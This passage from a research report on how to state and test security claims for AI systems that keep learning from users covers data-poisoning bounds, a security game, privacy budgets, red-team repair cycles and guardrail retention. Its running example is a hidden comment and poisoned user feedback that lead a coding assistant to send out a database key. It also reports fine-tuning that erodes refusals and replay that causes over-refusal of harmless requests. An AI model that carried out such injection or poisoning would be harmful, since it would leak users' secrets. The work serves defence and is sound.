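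Hours have a similar weakness, because one person may achieve far more in an hour than another. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how many hours its experts need to find a jailbreak, which is closer to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind than a count of attempts. But *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats effort as a complex variable that depends on the attacker's education, skill and experience. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked across several scenarios with little change, and four of them came from one participant each.

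The provider of a language model can therefore state a limit for attackers with a given budget and level of skill, without pretending that they choose at random. This limit covers only the strategies that the provider's testers thought of, so a more inventive attacker with the same budget may do much better. A cryptographer's limit for an encryption key, by contrast, covers every strategy within the budget, usually on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

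Effort also gives a way to handle updates. If version 1 takes an average effort of m₁ to breach and attackers spend e₁ on it, and so on for later versions, the chance of getting through the period without a breach is

S = exp(−(e₁/m₁ + e₂/m₂ + …))

provided the hazard rate is constant within each version. Suppose an attacker spends 20 hours on versions that take 100 hours to breach on average. An update then halves that figure to 50, and the attacker spends another 20 hours. The chance of a breach is 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if nothing had changed. It is higher still if the first 20 hours taught the attacker something that makes the later versions easier.

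To state security as a risk per month, the provider has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend in a month. Littlewood and colleagues set that problem aside because the answer depends so much on who wants to attack the system and what they would gain. A provider can also avoid the estimate by stating the risk limit for a fixed amount of effort and letting each customer judge whether its own attackers would spend more.

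Littlewood and colleagues also described attacks in which nearly all the effort comes before the system is in use. Someone who hides a flaw in a program during its development can trigger it later with almost no effort. Attackers can look for a chance to plant such a flaw in a learning system for as long as it keeps training on what its users do.

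## How can a definition allow for an attacker who helps train the system?

Anyone with an account on the hypothetical coding assistant can leave reactions that shape its next version. The security claim for the database key allowed the attacker ten such accounts but included no way to count what those accounts might do to the model. Cryptographers usually handle a complicated attacker by writing a game, a short program in which an attacker with listed powers plays against the system and the last line determines who won. Villa and colleagues wrote a game for AI systems that lets the attacker take part in training.

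### The game, line by line

The system trains in r rounds and then answers one query. Before the game starts, someone has to choose a list of the attacker's powers and a predicate φ. The predicate is a yes-or-no test of whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context, where the context is any other input to the model, such as documents and tool output.

1. The model and the attacker's notes start out empty.
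2. In each round, the provider draws a batch of training data.
3. If the attacker's list contains the flag "see model" for the previous round, the attacker gets to inspect the current model.
4. The attacker writes a replacement batch. The model trains on it if the list contains "inject learn" for this round, and otherwise trains on the original.
5. After the last round, an attacker with "see model" for that round can inspect the finished model. An attacker with "black box" can send it trial queries.
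6. The attacker chooses the final prompt and context. Without the flag "inject infer", the game deletes the context.
7. The model produces a result.
8. If φ accepts the result, the attacker loses.
9. A second predicate, ψ, examines the record of the whole game. If it classes the win as trivial, the attacker loses.
10. Otherwise the attacker wins.

The attacker in the coding example has "inject learn" in every round because of the ten accounts, "black box" because they can also ask questions, and "inject infer" because of the hidden comment. They don't have "see model" because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

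Villa and colleagues intend φ to cover everything that makes a result correct, useful and harmless, and they accept that nobody can write such a test as a program. A narrower φ is easier to program. For the database key, φ could accept any result whose commands don't send the key to an unapproved address. Software outside the model can check this.

The definition then compares the attacker with ordinary failure. A system is p-complete if it gives an acceptable result with probability at least p when nobody has interfered with its training. The attacker's advantage is

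Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

and the system is ε-secure, for that list of powers and that ψ, if no attacker with a reasonable amount of computing time has an advantage above ε. If an assistant fails 2 per cent of the time anyway and the attacker can raise that to 5 per cent, the advantage is 3 percentage points.

A small ε can be misleading on its own, because completeness has to hold for every way of choosing the prompt and context, including hostile ones. Suppose an attacker writes a hidden comment without studying the model, and it extracts the key one time in ten. Then p is at most 0.9, and the definition counts the leak as ordinary failure. Only the attacker's additional gain from inspecting, querying or poisoning the model counts toward ε. A provider should therefore publish both p and ε, since the chance of a non-trivial win can be as high as 1 − p + ε.

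"Reasonable" computing time also needs a number. Cryptographers let the time grow as a polynomial in the length of the key, but a finished assistant has no key length to vary, so its provider would have to state a fixed limit.

### Who may teach what?

Step 9 is there because a system that learns will repeat what it has been taught. In Villa and colleagues' example, an attacker teaches a model that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. The wrong answer violates φ, but it shows only that training works. If such wins counted, no system that learns from outsiders could be secure.

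However, ψ can also exclude too much. If it treated every win caused by the attacker's data as trivial, no successful poisoning attack would count as a win. Villa and colleagues say that ψ should depend on how the attacker changed each batch and on the final prompt, context and result, but they don't specify the rule. It would have to exclude many wins, because step 4 lets the attacker replace an entire batch, while a real attacker with ten accounts contributes only a tiny part of one.

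Suppose a developer repeatedly approves uploads of a configuration file containing the database key to the company's own backup server. If the assistant later makes the same upload on that project, it has done what its user taught it. Now suppose a stranger uses ten accounts to approve uploads to the stranger's own server, and the assistant sends somebody else's key there. The assistant learned from users' approvals in both cases, but in the second the key belonged to someone else. Under a sensible ψ, a win would therefore be trivial only if the key's owner, or somebody the owner had authorised, taught the assistant to make the upload.

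To apply that rule, the provider has to record which account each training example came from. It also has to stop what the system learns from one customer from affecting another's project. Separate memories for each project can do this, but shared weights mix what the system learns from everyone. Some cases stay hard even with good records. The maintainer of a popular library has good reason to teach the assistant a new setup command, but in the example the maintainer is the attacker. The definition can't set how much authority a maintainer should have, so a provider that uses it has to decide.

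The flags apply round by round, which suggests a partial solution. Villa and colleagues prove that if a provider combines a model that proposes results with another that accepts or rejects them, the pair's chance of failure is at most the sum of the two models' separate chances. The provider could let the first model learn from users and train the second only on data that outsiders can't reach. An attacker then couldn't teach the second model anything, so ψ would excuse none of its failures.

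### Learning that never stops

In the game, all training ends before the final query, and the trial queries in step 5 don't change the model. A deployed assistant, however, alternates between answering and learning, so even a failed attack produces a conversation that may be used as training data in the next update.

The provider could play a separate game for each version, with all earlier updates as its training rounds, and add up the chances of failure. In the game, however, the honest data in each batch come from a fixed source, regardless of what the model has been doing. The honest data for a product like Composer are users' reactions to the current version. If an attacker has made that version worse at some task, honest users will react differently, and their reactions will carry the attacker's influence into the next version.

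A branch of privacy research has a definition that does alternate. Naor and colleagues' *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) describes a system that starts with labelled examples, answers an endless series of queries and uses the queries themselves to update its internal state. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, added an attacker. Each query is honest with probability γ. Otherwise the attacker chooses it, having seen everything that went in and out before. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) treats this adaptive attacker as stronger than one who must fix all the queries in advance. If hᵣ is the version after r queries, Stemmer requires that

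Pr[some version hᵣ has an error rate above α] ≤ β

where the error rate is measured on honest queries. This is a limit on every version, with no end date.

Such systems exist in theory. The method splits the labelled examples into groups, finds a rule that fits each group, and answers queries by a vote among the rules, with some random noise added. The answered queries become the next set of labelled examples. Making this method robust takes roughly 1/(αγ) times as much initial data. For an error rate α of 5 per cent and an honest fraction of queries γ of 10 per cent, that is 200 times as much.

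Stemmer's system stays accurate even when 90 per cent of its queries are hostile, but it faces a weaker attacker than a chatbot does. The attacker supplies questions and the system labels them itself, so nobody can reward a wrong answer. The correct answers also never change. A coding assistant, by contrast, learns from users because it needs their judgements and because libraries change.

### How far can a share of bad data push a detector?

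Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a learner that accepts new data without checking it. Their detector turns each request to a web server into a point in space and keeps a running average of the points, which serves as the centre of normal traffic. It raises an alarm for any point more than one radius from the centre. After accepting a point x, it updates the centre c to

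c + (x − c)/n

so a larger n means slower learning.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre. The attacker's best move is then to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request, and to keep doing this as the region moves.

Let D be the distance the centre has moved in that direction, measured in radii, and let ν be the attacker's share of the data. An attacker's point moves the centre forward by 1/n. Honest points still cluster around the original centre, so on average each one pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per point is

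[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n

This is positive while D is small and reaches zero at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected position starts at zero and approaches this value without passing it. The limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data, 1 radius at 50 per cent and 9 radii at 90 per cent. An attacker with a small share can therefore move the expected position only slightly, however long the attack continues.

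The proof assumes that each point has the same independent chance ν of coming from the attacker. It also assumes that honest points keep the same average and lie within one radius of the original centre. The result limits the average displacement, so a single run may exceed that limit, although the variation between runs disappears as n and the number of points grow.

Kloft and Laskov also assume at first that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. They call this assumption artificial, and it matters a great deal for the larger figures. If honest points were spread evenly over a disc, a detector whose centre had moved by one radius would reject 61 per cent of them, and beyond two radii it would reject them all, leaving nothing to pull the centre back. The limits of 1 and 9 radii follow from the assumptions, but they are not reliable for a real detector.

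To remove the assumption, Kloft and Laskov add a rule that restores a safe copy and stops learning when the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points. The limit becomes

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 before.

They tested the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 types of exploit. Depending on the exploit, the formula predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. For the exploit with the highest figure, a simulated attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

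A provider can't find ν by examining its model, because ν depends on how easily one person can open many accounts. The overall share can also be the wrong one to measure. If the assistant has a million users, ten accounts are one in 100,000 of the total, but they may supply most of the reactions to one obscure library. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, all the honest data pull back a single centre, but a language model can learn something about one library that data about other libraries never correct.

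### What forgetting changes

In a detector with a fixed n, old data gradually lose their influence. Kloft and Laskov compared this detector with one in which all data keep their influence, in the case where the attacker supplies every new point. After i points, the centre of the first detector has moved i/n radii. The centre of the second has moved at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, because each new point shifts it less than the one before. With n at 1,000, moving the centre five radii takes 5,000 points in the first detector and at least 147,000 in the second.

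That case against forgetting is much weaker when the attacker supplies only a share of the data. A detector that remembers everything gives less weight to each new point, honest or not. The pull from the attacker's points and the pull from honest ones still balance at ν/(1 − ν), so both detectors have the same limit and differ only in how fast they approach it. If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data and n starts at 1,000, the forgetful detector gets 99 per cent of the way to the limit after about 4,800 points, and the detector that remembers everything does so after about 126,000.

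Forgetting helps once the attack stops. After another n honest points, the forgetful detector has lost about 63 per cent of the displacement. A detector that remembers everything recovers that much only when its total data have grown to 2.7 times their size when the attack stopped, so an older detector takes longer to recover. Remembering everything also makes a detector adapt very slowly when normal traffic changes.

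Defending against an attacker is harder when the data can also change for legitimate reasons. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied methods that fit each new batch of data while limiting how far the model moves from its previous version. They proved that if an attacker shifts a constant share of the batches, in some cases no such method is guaranteed to converge on the correct model. The poisoned batches look statistically like legitimate change, so a method that resists one also resists the other. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's result that a steady attack leaves a small, permanent displacement.

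Hu and Duan prove a stronger guarantee for the case where the attacker poisons only K of T batches. Their method compares the last two updates and discards both if they differ too much. The remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, so doubling the number of poisoned batches requires four times as much data to keep the same bound. The proof covers linear models with one correct answer and attackers who change only the labels.

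In an experiment on images, the check found all 10 poisoned batches among the 100. In the test that used a pretrained model, accuracy stayed fairly steady during the attack, so a provider that watched only accuracy could have missed it.

### An attacker who watches every update

Most proofs about poisoning assume that the attacker corrupts a dataset once, before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) allows for an attacker who sees the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned example based on it.

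The argument assumes that the system's versions form a Markov process, meaning that the next version depends only on the current version and the next example. An update rule F turns the current version θ and an example z into the next version, θ′ = F(θ, z). With a fixed probability, the attacker chooses z from a set of permitted examples; otherwise, z comes from honest users. Let h(θ) be the harm that version θ does. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of h.

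Nobody can try every strategy, so Bose and colleagues look for a limit that holds for all of them. Choose any function λ that gives each version a score. It helps to think of the score as how well placed the attacker is to do harm later. Now find the largest value, over every version θ and every permitted poisoned example, of

E[λ(θ′)] + h(θ) − λ(θ)

where E means the average over the honest data and any randomness in the update. Call this largest value B. Then no attacker can make the long-run average harm exceed B.

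The reason is simple bookkeeping. By the choice of B, the harm at each step satisfies

h(θ) ≤ B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]

When we add up many steps, the score at the end of one step cancels the score at the start of the next, so only the first and last scores remain. If the scores are bounded, dividing by a large number of steps makes these two negligible. An attacker who does more than B of harm in one version must end up in a worse position for the next.

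The method also gives Kloft and Laskov's limit. Let the harm be the displacement D and the score be nD/(1 − ν). At each step, the score changes by at most ν/(1 − ν) − D on average, so the average change plus the harm D is at most ν/(1 − ν), whatever the current position.

Any λ gives a valid limit, but a poorly chosen λ gives a limit too high to be useful, and a good λ is difficult to find. Bose and colleagues found good values for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and add up the results. They used the certificates to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested them on pairs of images, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with attackers supplying between 1 and 5 per cent of the examples. The harm from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit, though stronger attacks might come closer to it.

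The researchers came closest to a language model with a system that scored chatbot answers for helpfulness. A fixed language model, BERT, turned each answer into numbers, and only the linear scorer that took those numbers as input learned. The researchers leave deep learning to future work.

For the database key, the provider could define h as the chance that a version leaks the key in one attempt. The certificate would then limit only the average success rate, which is little help against an attacker who waits for a bad version.

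### A privacy budget that runs down

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence what a system does. In the version that Stemmer uses, a randomised procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set F of outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ F] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, unrelated to the ε in Villa and colleagues' game. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

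The definition is meant to protect secrets, and would help stop a model from memorising a key that appeared in somebody's session. It also limits poisoning, because F can be any outcome, including "the assistant sends out the key". Suppose δ is zero and the guarantee protects whole accounts with a budget of 0.1 each. Ten accounts can then multiply the probability of a leak by at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, so a risk of 0.1 per cent without them could rise to at most 0.27 per cent. This bound covers only the accounts' effect through training. The hidden comment isn't training data, so the baseline risk has to include its effect.

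A system that publishes something once can use its whole privacy budget at once. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) points out that industrial uses mostly collect people's data repeatedly, for instance every day. Under continual observation, the guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of outputs. A claim about a system whose versions change over a month needs that coverage.

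Each time the provider trains on the same person's data, it uses more of the budget. If an account contributes to 144 updates in a month and each uses 0.1, simple addition gives 14.4. The corresponding factor, e^14.4, is about 1.8 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. To keep the monthly total at 0.1, each update could use only about 0.0007, and the provider would have to add much more noise to the training. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but it still grows with each update. The provider could instead use each account's data only once, but it would then learn less from its regular customers.

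For some tasks, publishing answers continually unavoidably increases the error. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* for two problems that involve finding the largest of several totals. With T inputs and an answer after each, the worst-case error is at least about T^(1/3) times that of the best method that answers once at the end. For 1,000 inputs, that is ten times the error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

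Everlasting prediction avoids running out of privacy budget by replacing its data. When nearly all the voting rules agree on an answer, that answer reveals almost nothing about any one record and uses almost none of the budget. The system can therefore label more new queries than it had original examples, then use those labeled queries as its new data. An attacker can interfere with this by choosing queries on which the rules disagree, because answering them uses more of the budget.

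### Does privacy make learning impossible?

Villa and colleagues argue that this kind of privacy conflicts with usefulness. In their example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled pictures. An observer knows every training example except one and has to guess which of two candidates is the missing one. Here ε is the most by which the observer's chance of guessing correctly can exceed one half.

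Flip the labels one at a time, from "cat" to "dog" and from "dog" to "cat". No single flip can change the probability of any given answer by more than 2ε, because otherwise the observer could guess better than the limit allows. After n flips, every label is reversed, and a good classifier has to give the opposite answers. If it was right with probability p, its chance of giving the original answer must have fallen from p to 1 − p. Hence 2p − 1 ≤ 2nε, or

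p ≤ 1/2 + nε

Cryptographers normally require ε to be negligible, meaning far smaller than 1/n. The classifier is then hardly better than a coin toss.

The calculation is right, but the conflict comes from applying the cryptographers' requirement here. With a million pictures and ε at 0.01, the formula gives p an upper limit of 10,000.5, which doesn't restrict a probability at all. The limit falls to 51 per cent only when ε is one in 100 million. Privacy researchers usually choose an ε that doesn't shrink as the data grow. They want to hide each person's contribution while learning what a million people's data have in common, and reversing that lesson in the flipping argument requires changing all million labels.

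A differentially private shared model still has trouble learning rare knowledge. If only one developer in the world uses a certain private library, the model can learn almost nothing about it from that developer's corrections. This is desirable for the database key, because the privacy budget also strictly limits what a lone attacker can teach the shared model. To use the developer's corrections, the provider could keep them in a memory used only for that developer's projects.

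### From averages to language models

None of these results covers a product like Composer. Kloft and Laskov's learner is a single average, and Bose and colleagues' certificates apply to linear models. A language model has billions of weights that interact, and nobody has found a useful λ for one.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, get closer with a proof that doesn't depend on how the model works. They divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, train one copy of the model on each, and let the copies vote. A poisoned example belongs to only one shard, so it can corrupt only one vote, even if it gives the attacker complete control of that copy. If 500 copies all vote for the same tool, the attacker needs to corrupt about half of them to change the result.

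One experiment used 50,000 examples to train 500 copies of a billion-weight model to choose the right tool for a request. For the median request in the test, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system choose a different valid tool. The system chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without this training. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them at the same time removes the delay, but the provider has to pay for far more hardware.

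Longer texts are harder to protect because each token depends on the ones before it. Tests used 20 copies of models with 1 to 4 billion weights, trained on people's preferences between answers. If an attacker altered one training example, the best method guaranteed that, on average, about the first eight tokens would stay the same. With nine altered examples, it guaranteed about one token. Guaranteeing that a particular harmful text won't appear is easier, because the attacker then has to produce that text rather than change any part of the output.

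Voting also helped against an actual attack that poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. In the worst case for the ordinary model, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time, and voting cut this to 5.7 per cent.

These certificates assume a fixed set of training data, and permanently assigning each account to one shard may not be enough to extend them to a learning system. Ten accounts could then directly corrupt at most ten copies, but users in every shard react to the answer that wins the vote. When the vote is close, ten corrupted copies can change the winner, and honest users' reactions to the attacker's answer will then train the other copies. After enough updates, the attacker may have influenced far more than ten copies.

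## When does finding and fixing weaknesses make a changing system secure?

Attackers can influence a learning system through its updates, but its provider can also use updates to repair it. In December 2025, OpenAI described a security update to the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. After automated testing found a new kind of prompt injection, the company trained a new model to resist such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI doesn't expect this work to end. According to Fortune (2025), the company thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

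Vassilev, who argues that some prompt will defeat any fixed set of guardrails, recommends a similar routine in NIST's June press release. Red teams, who play the attacker, constantly search for new attacks. The provider keeps updating its guardrails to stop the attacks they find, and prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through.

A provider that works this way can make a claim about its repair process rather than any one version. The strength of that claim depends on whether testers find the attacks and whether the repairs work and last.

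### Why a fixed set of attacks can run out

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, divide this work into rounds. Let X be the set of attacks under consideration, and let Dₜ be the ones that the defence stops at the start of round t. The open attacks are the rest:

Vₜ = X − Dₜ

If the system's outputs are partly random, "stops" can mean that the attack succeeds less often than a chosen limit. The main theorem requires three assumptions.

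1. Discovery: in every round, each open attack has at least a probability ε of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
2. Repair: if testers find an attack, the next version stops it.
3. Retention: each version stops everything that the version before it stopped.

A given attack survives each round with probability at most 1 − ε, so the chance that it is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If X contains N attacks, the chance that any of them is still open is at most the sum of their separate chances:

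N(1 − ε)ᵗ

This shrinks towards zero, so the provider eventually closes every attack with probability 1. To bring the chance that anything is still open down to δ, it is enough to run

t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks, a 1 per cent chance of discovery per round and 95 per cent confidence, that comes to 991 rounds. At five hours a round, the pace that Cursor reported for new Composer checkpoints, the work would take about 206 days.

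In this formula, the number of attacks matters much less than the chance of finding each one. A million attacks would take 1,682 rounds, less than twice as many. But if that chance were 0.1 per cent, even 1,000 attacks would take 9,904 rounds, or more than five and a half years.

A 1 per cent chance for every open attack is a demanding assumption. If testers try one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round, and each repair stops only that attack, they need 7,485 rounds on average to close them all, because near the end almost every test repeats an attack that no longer works. If the 1,000 attacks instead form 50 families of 20, and one repair closes a whole family, the average falls to 225 rounds. Real sets of attacks are too large to work through one prompt at a time, so in practice security depends almost entirely on repairs that also stop attacks the testers haven't tried.

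The theorem also holds if repairs sometimes fail, as long as a failed repair doesn't undo earlier ones. If half the repairs fail, the limit on the number of rounds doubles.

None of this limits what attackers achieve in the meantime. A provider may discover an attack because a customer has lost a database key. That discovery counts towards the theorem and may protect other customers, but it comes too late to protect the customer who lost the key.

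### When new attacks keep appearing

The set of possible attacks also grows. For example, a model that accepts longer prompts is open to attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions.

Suppose that two new attacks become possible in each round, and the provider then closes the oldest open one. The provider closes attack 100 in round 100, and eventually closes every attack. But the number of open attacks grows by one each round, so 100 are open after round 100 and 1,000 after round 1,000.

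Majumdar and Chavan prove a general version of this. If each attack has some minimum chance of discovery from the moment it becomes possible, and repairs work and last, the provider will eventually close each attack for good. But there may never be a time when all of them are closed, so the result is compatible with Vassilev's argument that every version misses something. It also doesn't help a customer much, because an attacker needs only one attack that works today.

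Testers can be certain to find an attack eventually even if their chance of finding it falls each round, provided it doesn't fall too fast. A chance of 1/t in round t, starting with round 2, falls slowly enough, but with 1/t² there is a 50 per cent chance that they never find the attack. A provider that looks for old kinds of attack less and less often may therefore leave some of them open permanently.

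### When repairs come undone

Learning threatens retention most directly, since later updates can overwrite repairs. This report illustrates the effect with its own model, which is not from Majumdar and Chavan's paper. In each round, the provider has a 1 per cent chance of closing each open attack, and each closed attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of reopening.

Let u be the share of attacks that are open. The share stops changing when as many attacks reopen as close:

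0.01u = 0.001(1 − u)

This gives u = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Of 1,000 attacks, about 91 are open at any given time, however long the provider keeps working. Which ones are open changes, because an attack stays open for an average of 100 rounds (21 days), then closed for an average of 1,000 (208 days) before it reopens. With perfect retention, the provider could be 95 per cent confident after 991 rounds that it had closed every attack, but here it should still expect about 91 to be open.

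The provider can lower this level by closing attacks faster or by preventing more closed attacks from reopening. Either doubling the chance of closing an open attack or halving the chance that a closed one reopens cuts the open share to just under 5 per cent. To keep the average open share below 1 in 1,000 without closing attacks faster, the provider would have to reduce the chance of reopening to about 1 in 100,000 per round.

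A provider whose system can lose earlier fixes therefore shouldn't promise to eventually close every known attack. It can promise to keep the share of known attacks that still work below a stated level, but even that is harder than in the model, because a single bad update could reopen many attacks at once.

### Do repairs survive later training?

The reopening rate of 0.1 per cent is invented, and published experiments suggest very different rates for different kinds of repair.

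In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) applied several repairs in sequence and found that earlier repairs lost most of their effect. Each patch is a short string of learned numbers placed before every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One patch cut Llama-2-7B's rate of toxic responses to a set of provocative prompts from 100 to 43 per cent. After two more stages of training, against gender bias and harmful requests, the rate rose to 85 per cent. When the team instead froze the earlier patches and added new ones, it reached 93 per cent. A repair can stop working even if nobody changes it, because something added later interferes with it.

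In that test, the system lost about three-quarters of the protection in two updates. But each update taught it a new kind of behaviour, and a five-hour update to a coding assistant may change much less.

Ordinary training can also weaken refusals over several updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The models complied with more harmful requests after every order. On average, compliance rose from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral-7B. Training on science questions as the first update raised Llama's rate to only 10.4 per cent, but the orders that ended with science questions left it at 47.7 per cent on average. The damage from an update depends on the updates before it, so a provider can't measure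 how often one update reopens weaknesses and assume that the rate will stay the same.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored safety examples into later training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on school mathematics. Attacks succeeded 66.0 per cent of the time after ordinary training, but only 0.5 per cent with a form of replay that also preserves the original model's outputs on the stored examples. When 30 per cent of the new training data were harmful, replay held the rate to 4.8 per cent. A method without stored examples did almost as well when 10 per cent of the data were harmful, with a rate of 2.7 per cent, but its rate rose to 55.6 per cent when 20 per cent were harmful. A provider therefore can't assume that a method that withstands a small poisoning attack will withstand one twice as large.

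Replay can also make a model refuse too much. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral directly on stored refusals and harmless answers, its compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0 per cent, but it refused 66.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.0 per cent in the original model. Training it instead to match the original model's outputs on the same examples raised those refusals to only 18.1 per cent, but left harmful compliance at 46.7 per cent. This second method is close to pure retention, which preserves a model's weaknesses as well as its earlier repairs.

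Even a steady average doesn't prove that each repair lasted, since newly blocked attacks can offset old ones that work again. Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest that providers keep two growing lists, one of attacks and one of harmless prompts. An updated input filter must block every attack on the first list and let through every harmless prompt on the second. Without the second list, a filter that blocks everything would pass. If the system's outputs are random, the provider also has to state an acceptable failure rate.

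### A guardrail that kept its repairs

The most encouraging evidence comes from a guardrail product made by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes the guardrail, a small language model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. When it misses a new kind of threat, an automated system generates about 4,000 examples and adds a selection of them to the data it has kept from earlier threats. The system then trains a new guardrail from the original base model, so damage in one version's weights doesn't carry over to the next.

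Ming and colleagues score each version from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of harmful conversations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A new version can go into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The first repair, against harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, scored 96.65 when it was new and 96.24 five versions later. None of the next four repairs lost more than a point.

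Each repair took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed only on an attack in a language that its data generators handled poorly. A person still has to confirm each threat before training begins, partly to make the process hard to poison.

The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so a guardrail could lose four points on the same threat in each of five updates and pass every time. That didn't happen here. The scores don't measure how the guardrail would do against attackers who study each new version and adapt.

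Finding new weaknesses can be a bigger problem than retaining earlier skills. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that updates itself when prompts look unusual, and in the paper's own tests it adapted to new attacks without losing its earlier skills. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two new kinds of misinformation, its detector never triggered because the text looked ordinary. The chance of discovery was zero, so more rounds of finding and fixing would not have helped. Sangfor finds such gaps mainly through its customers.

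Repairs also tend to leave some weaknesses in place. In *ARES* (2026), testers found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5 per cent before a repair and 4.3 per cent after it. Trying to remove the rest typically made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Retention looks achievable for a separate guardrail that the provider rebuilds from stored cases, but much less certain for a large model whose own weights keep changing. A new release can be weaker than the last, even from a leading developer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the two types of attack that both models faced succeeded 2.72 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. *TRACE* (2026) proposes training a safety patch against a series of simulated later versions, so that the patch doesn't depend on one checkpoint. But none of these experiments followed a repair through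 hundreds of real updates, and a product like Composer could go through that many in a few months.

### Making attacks too expensive

Even if some attacks always remain open, the provider can try to make them impractical to find. Vassilev aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". OpenAI similarly plans to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

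An attacker may give up well before running out of money, if the expected gain is too small. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The provider chooses m, the rate at which it finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, and μ, the rate at which it ends an attack that has succeeded. The attacker then chooses an amount of effort, a. With r as the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, the attacker finds the weakness first with probability

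ra/(ra + m)

A successful attack lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time. If effort costs c per unit, the attacker's expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort earns less. Attacking is therefore not worthwhile if

mμ ≥ vr/c

Suppose v is 4 and the other quantities are all 1. The attacker's best choice is then one unit of effort, which succeeds half the time. If the provider doubles both its rates, mμ reaches 4 and the attacker stays away.

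Deterrence may cost the provider more than it saves. In the same example, suppose a successful attack costs the provider 8 per unit of time. Full deterrence is the best choice if raising m by one unit costs at most 1, or if raising μ by one unit costs at most 0.25. If both cost more, the provider does better by accepting some successful attacks. These numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not fit them to real attacks.

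If discovery (m) stays the same, faster repair (a higher μ) makes attacks shorter and less likely to succeed, because the attacker has less to gain and so puts in less effort. But a provider that can buy faster repair may spend less on discovery. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a provider that can improve only discovery chooses m = 2.78 and leaves μ at 1, while a provider that can improve both chooses m = 1.21 and μ = 2.30. In this model, the provider's choices affect the attacker's chance of success only through the product mμ, which is the same in both cases, so the attacker succeeds 58 per cent of the time either way. The expected time under attack, however, falls from 0.58 to 0.25 units.

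The model fits the stolen database key less well, because it assumes that the attacker earns money steadily until the provider repairs the system. A thief with the key might copy the whole customer database within minutes, and no later repair would get the data back. If the gain is a single sum G, the speed of repair drops out of the calculation, and the provider can deter the attacker only if

m ≥ Gr/c

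The provider then has to rely on finding the weakness first. Vassilev points out that attackers who find a flaw in one company's system soon use it on others with the same weakness. If one hidden comment works against a thousand equally valuable projects, G is a thousand times larger, and the provider has to discover weaknesses a thousand times as fast.

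## How can a claim about a changing system be tested?

A provider that keeps repairing its system still has to show how often attacks succeed, and show it again after each update. This rate is easiest to calculate when the system doesn't change during the test.

### How many failed attacks are enough?

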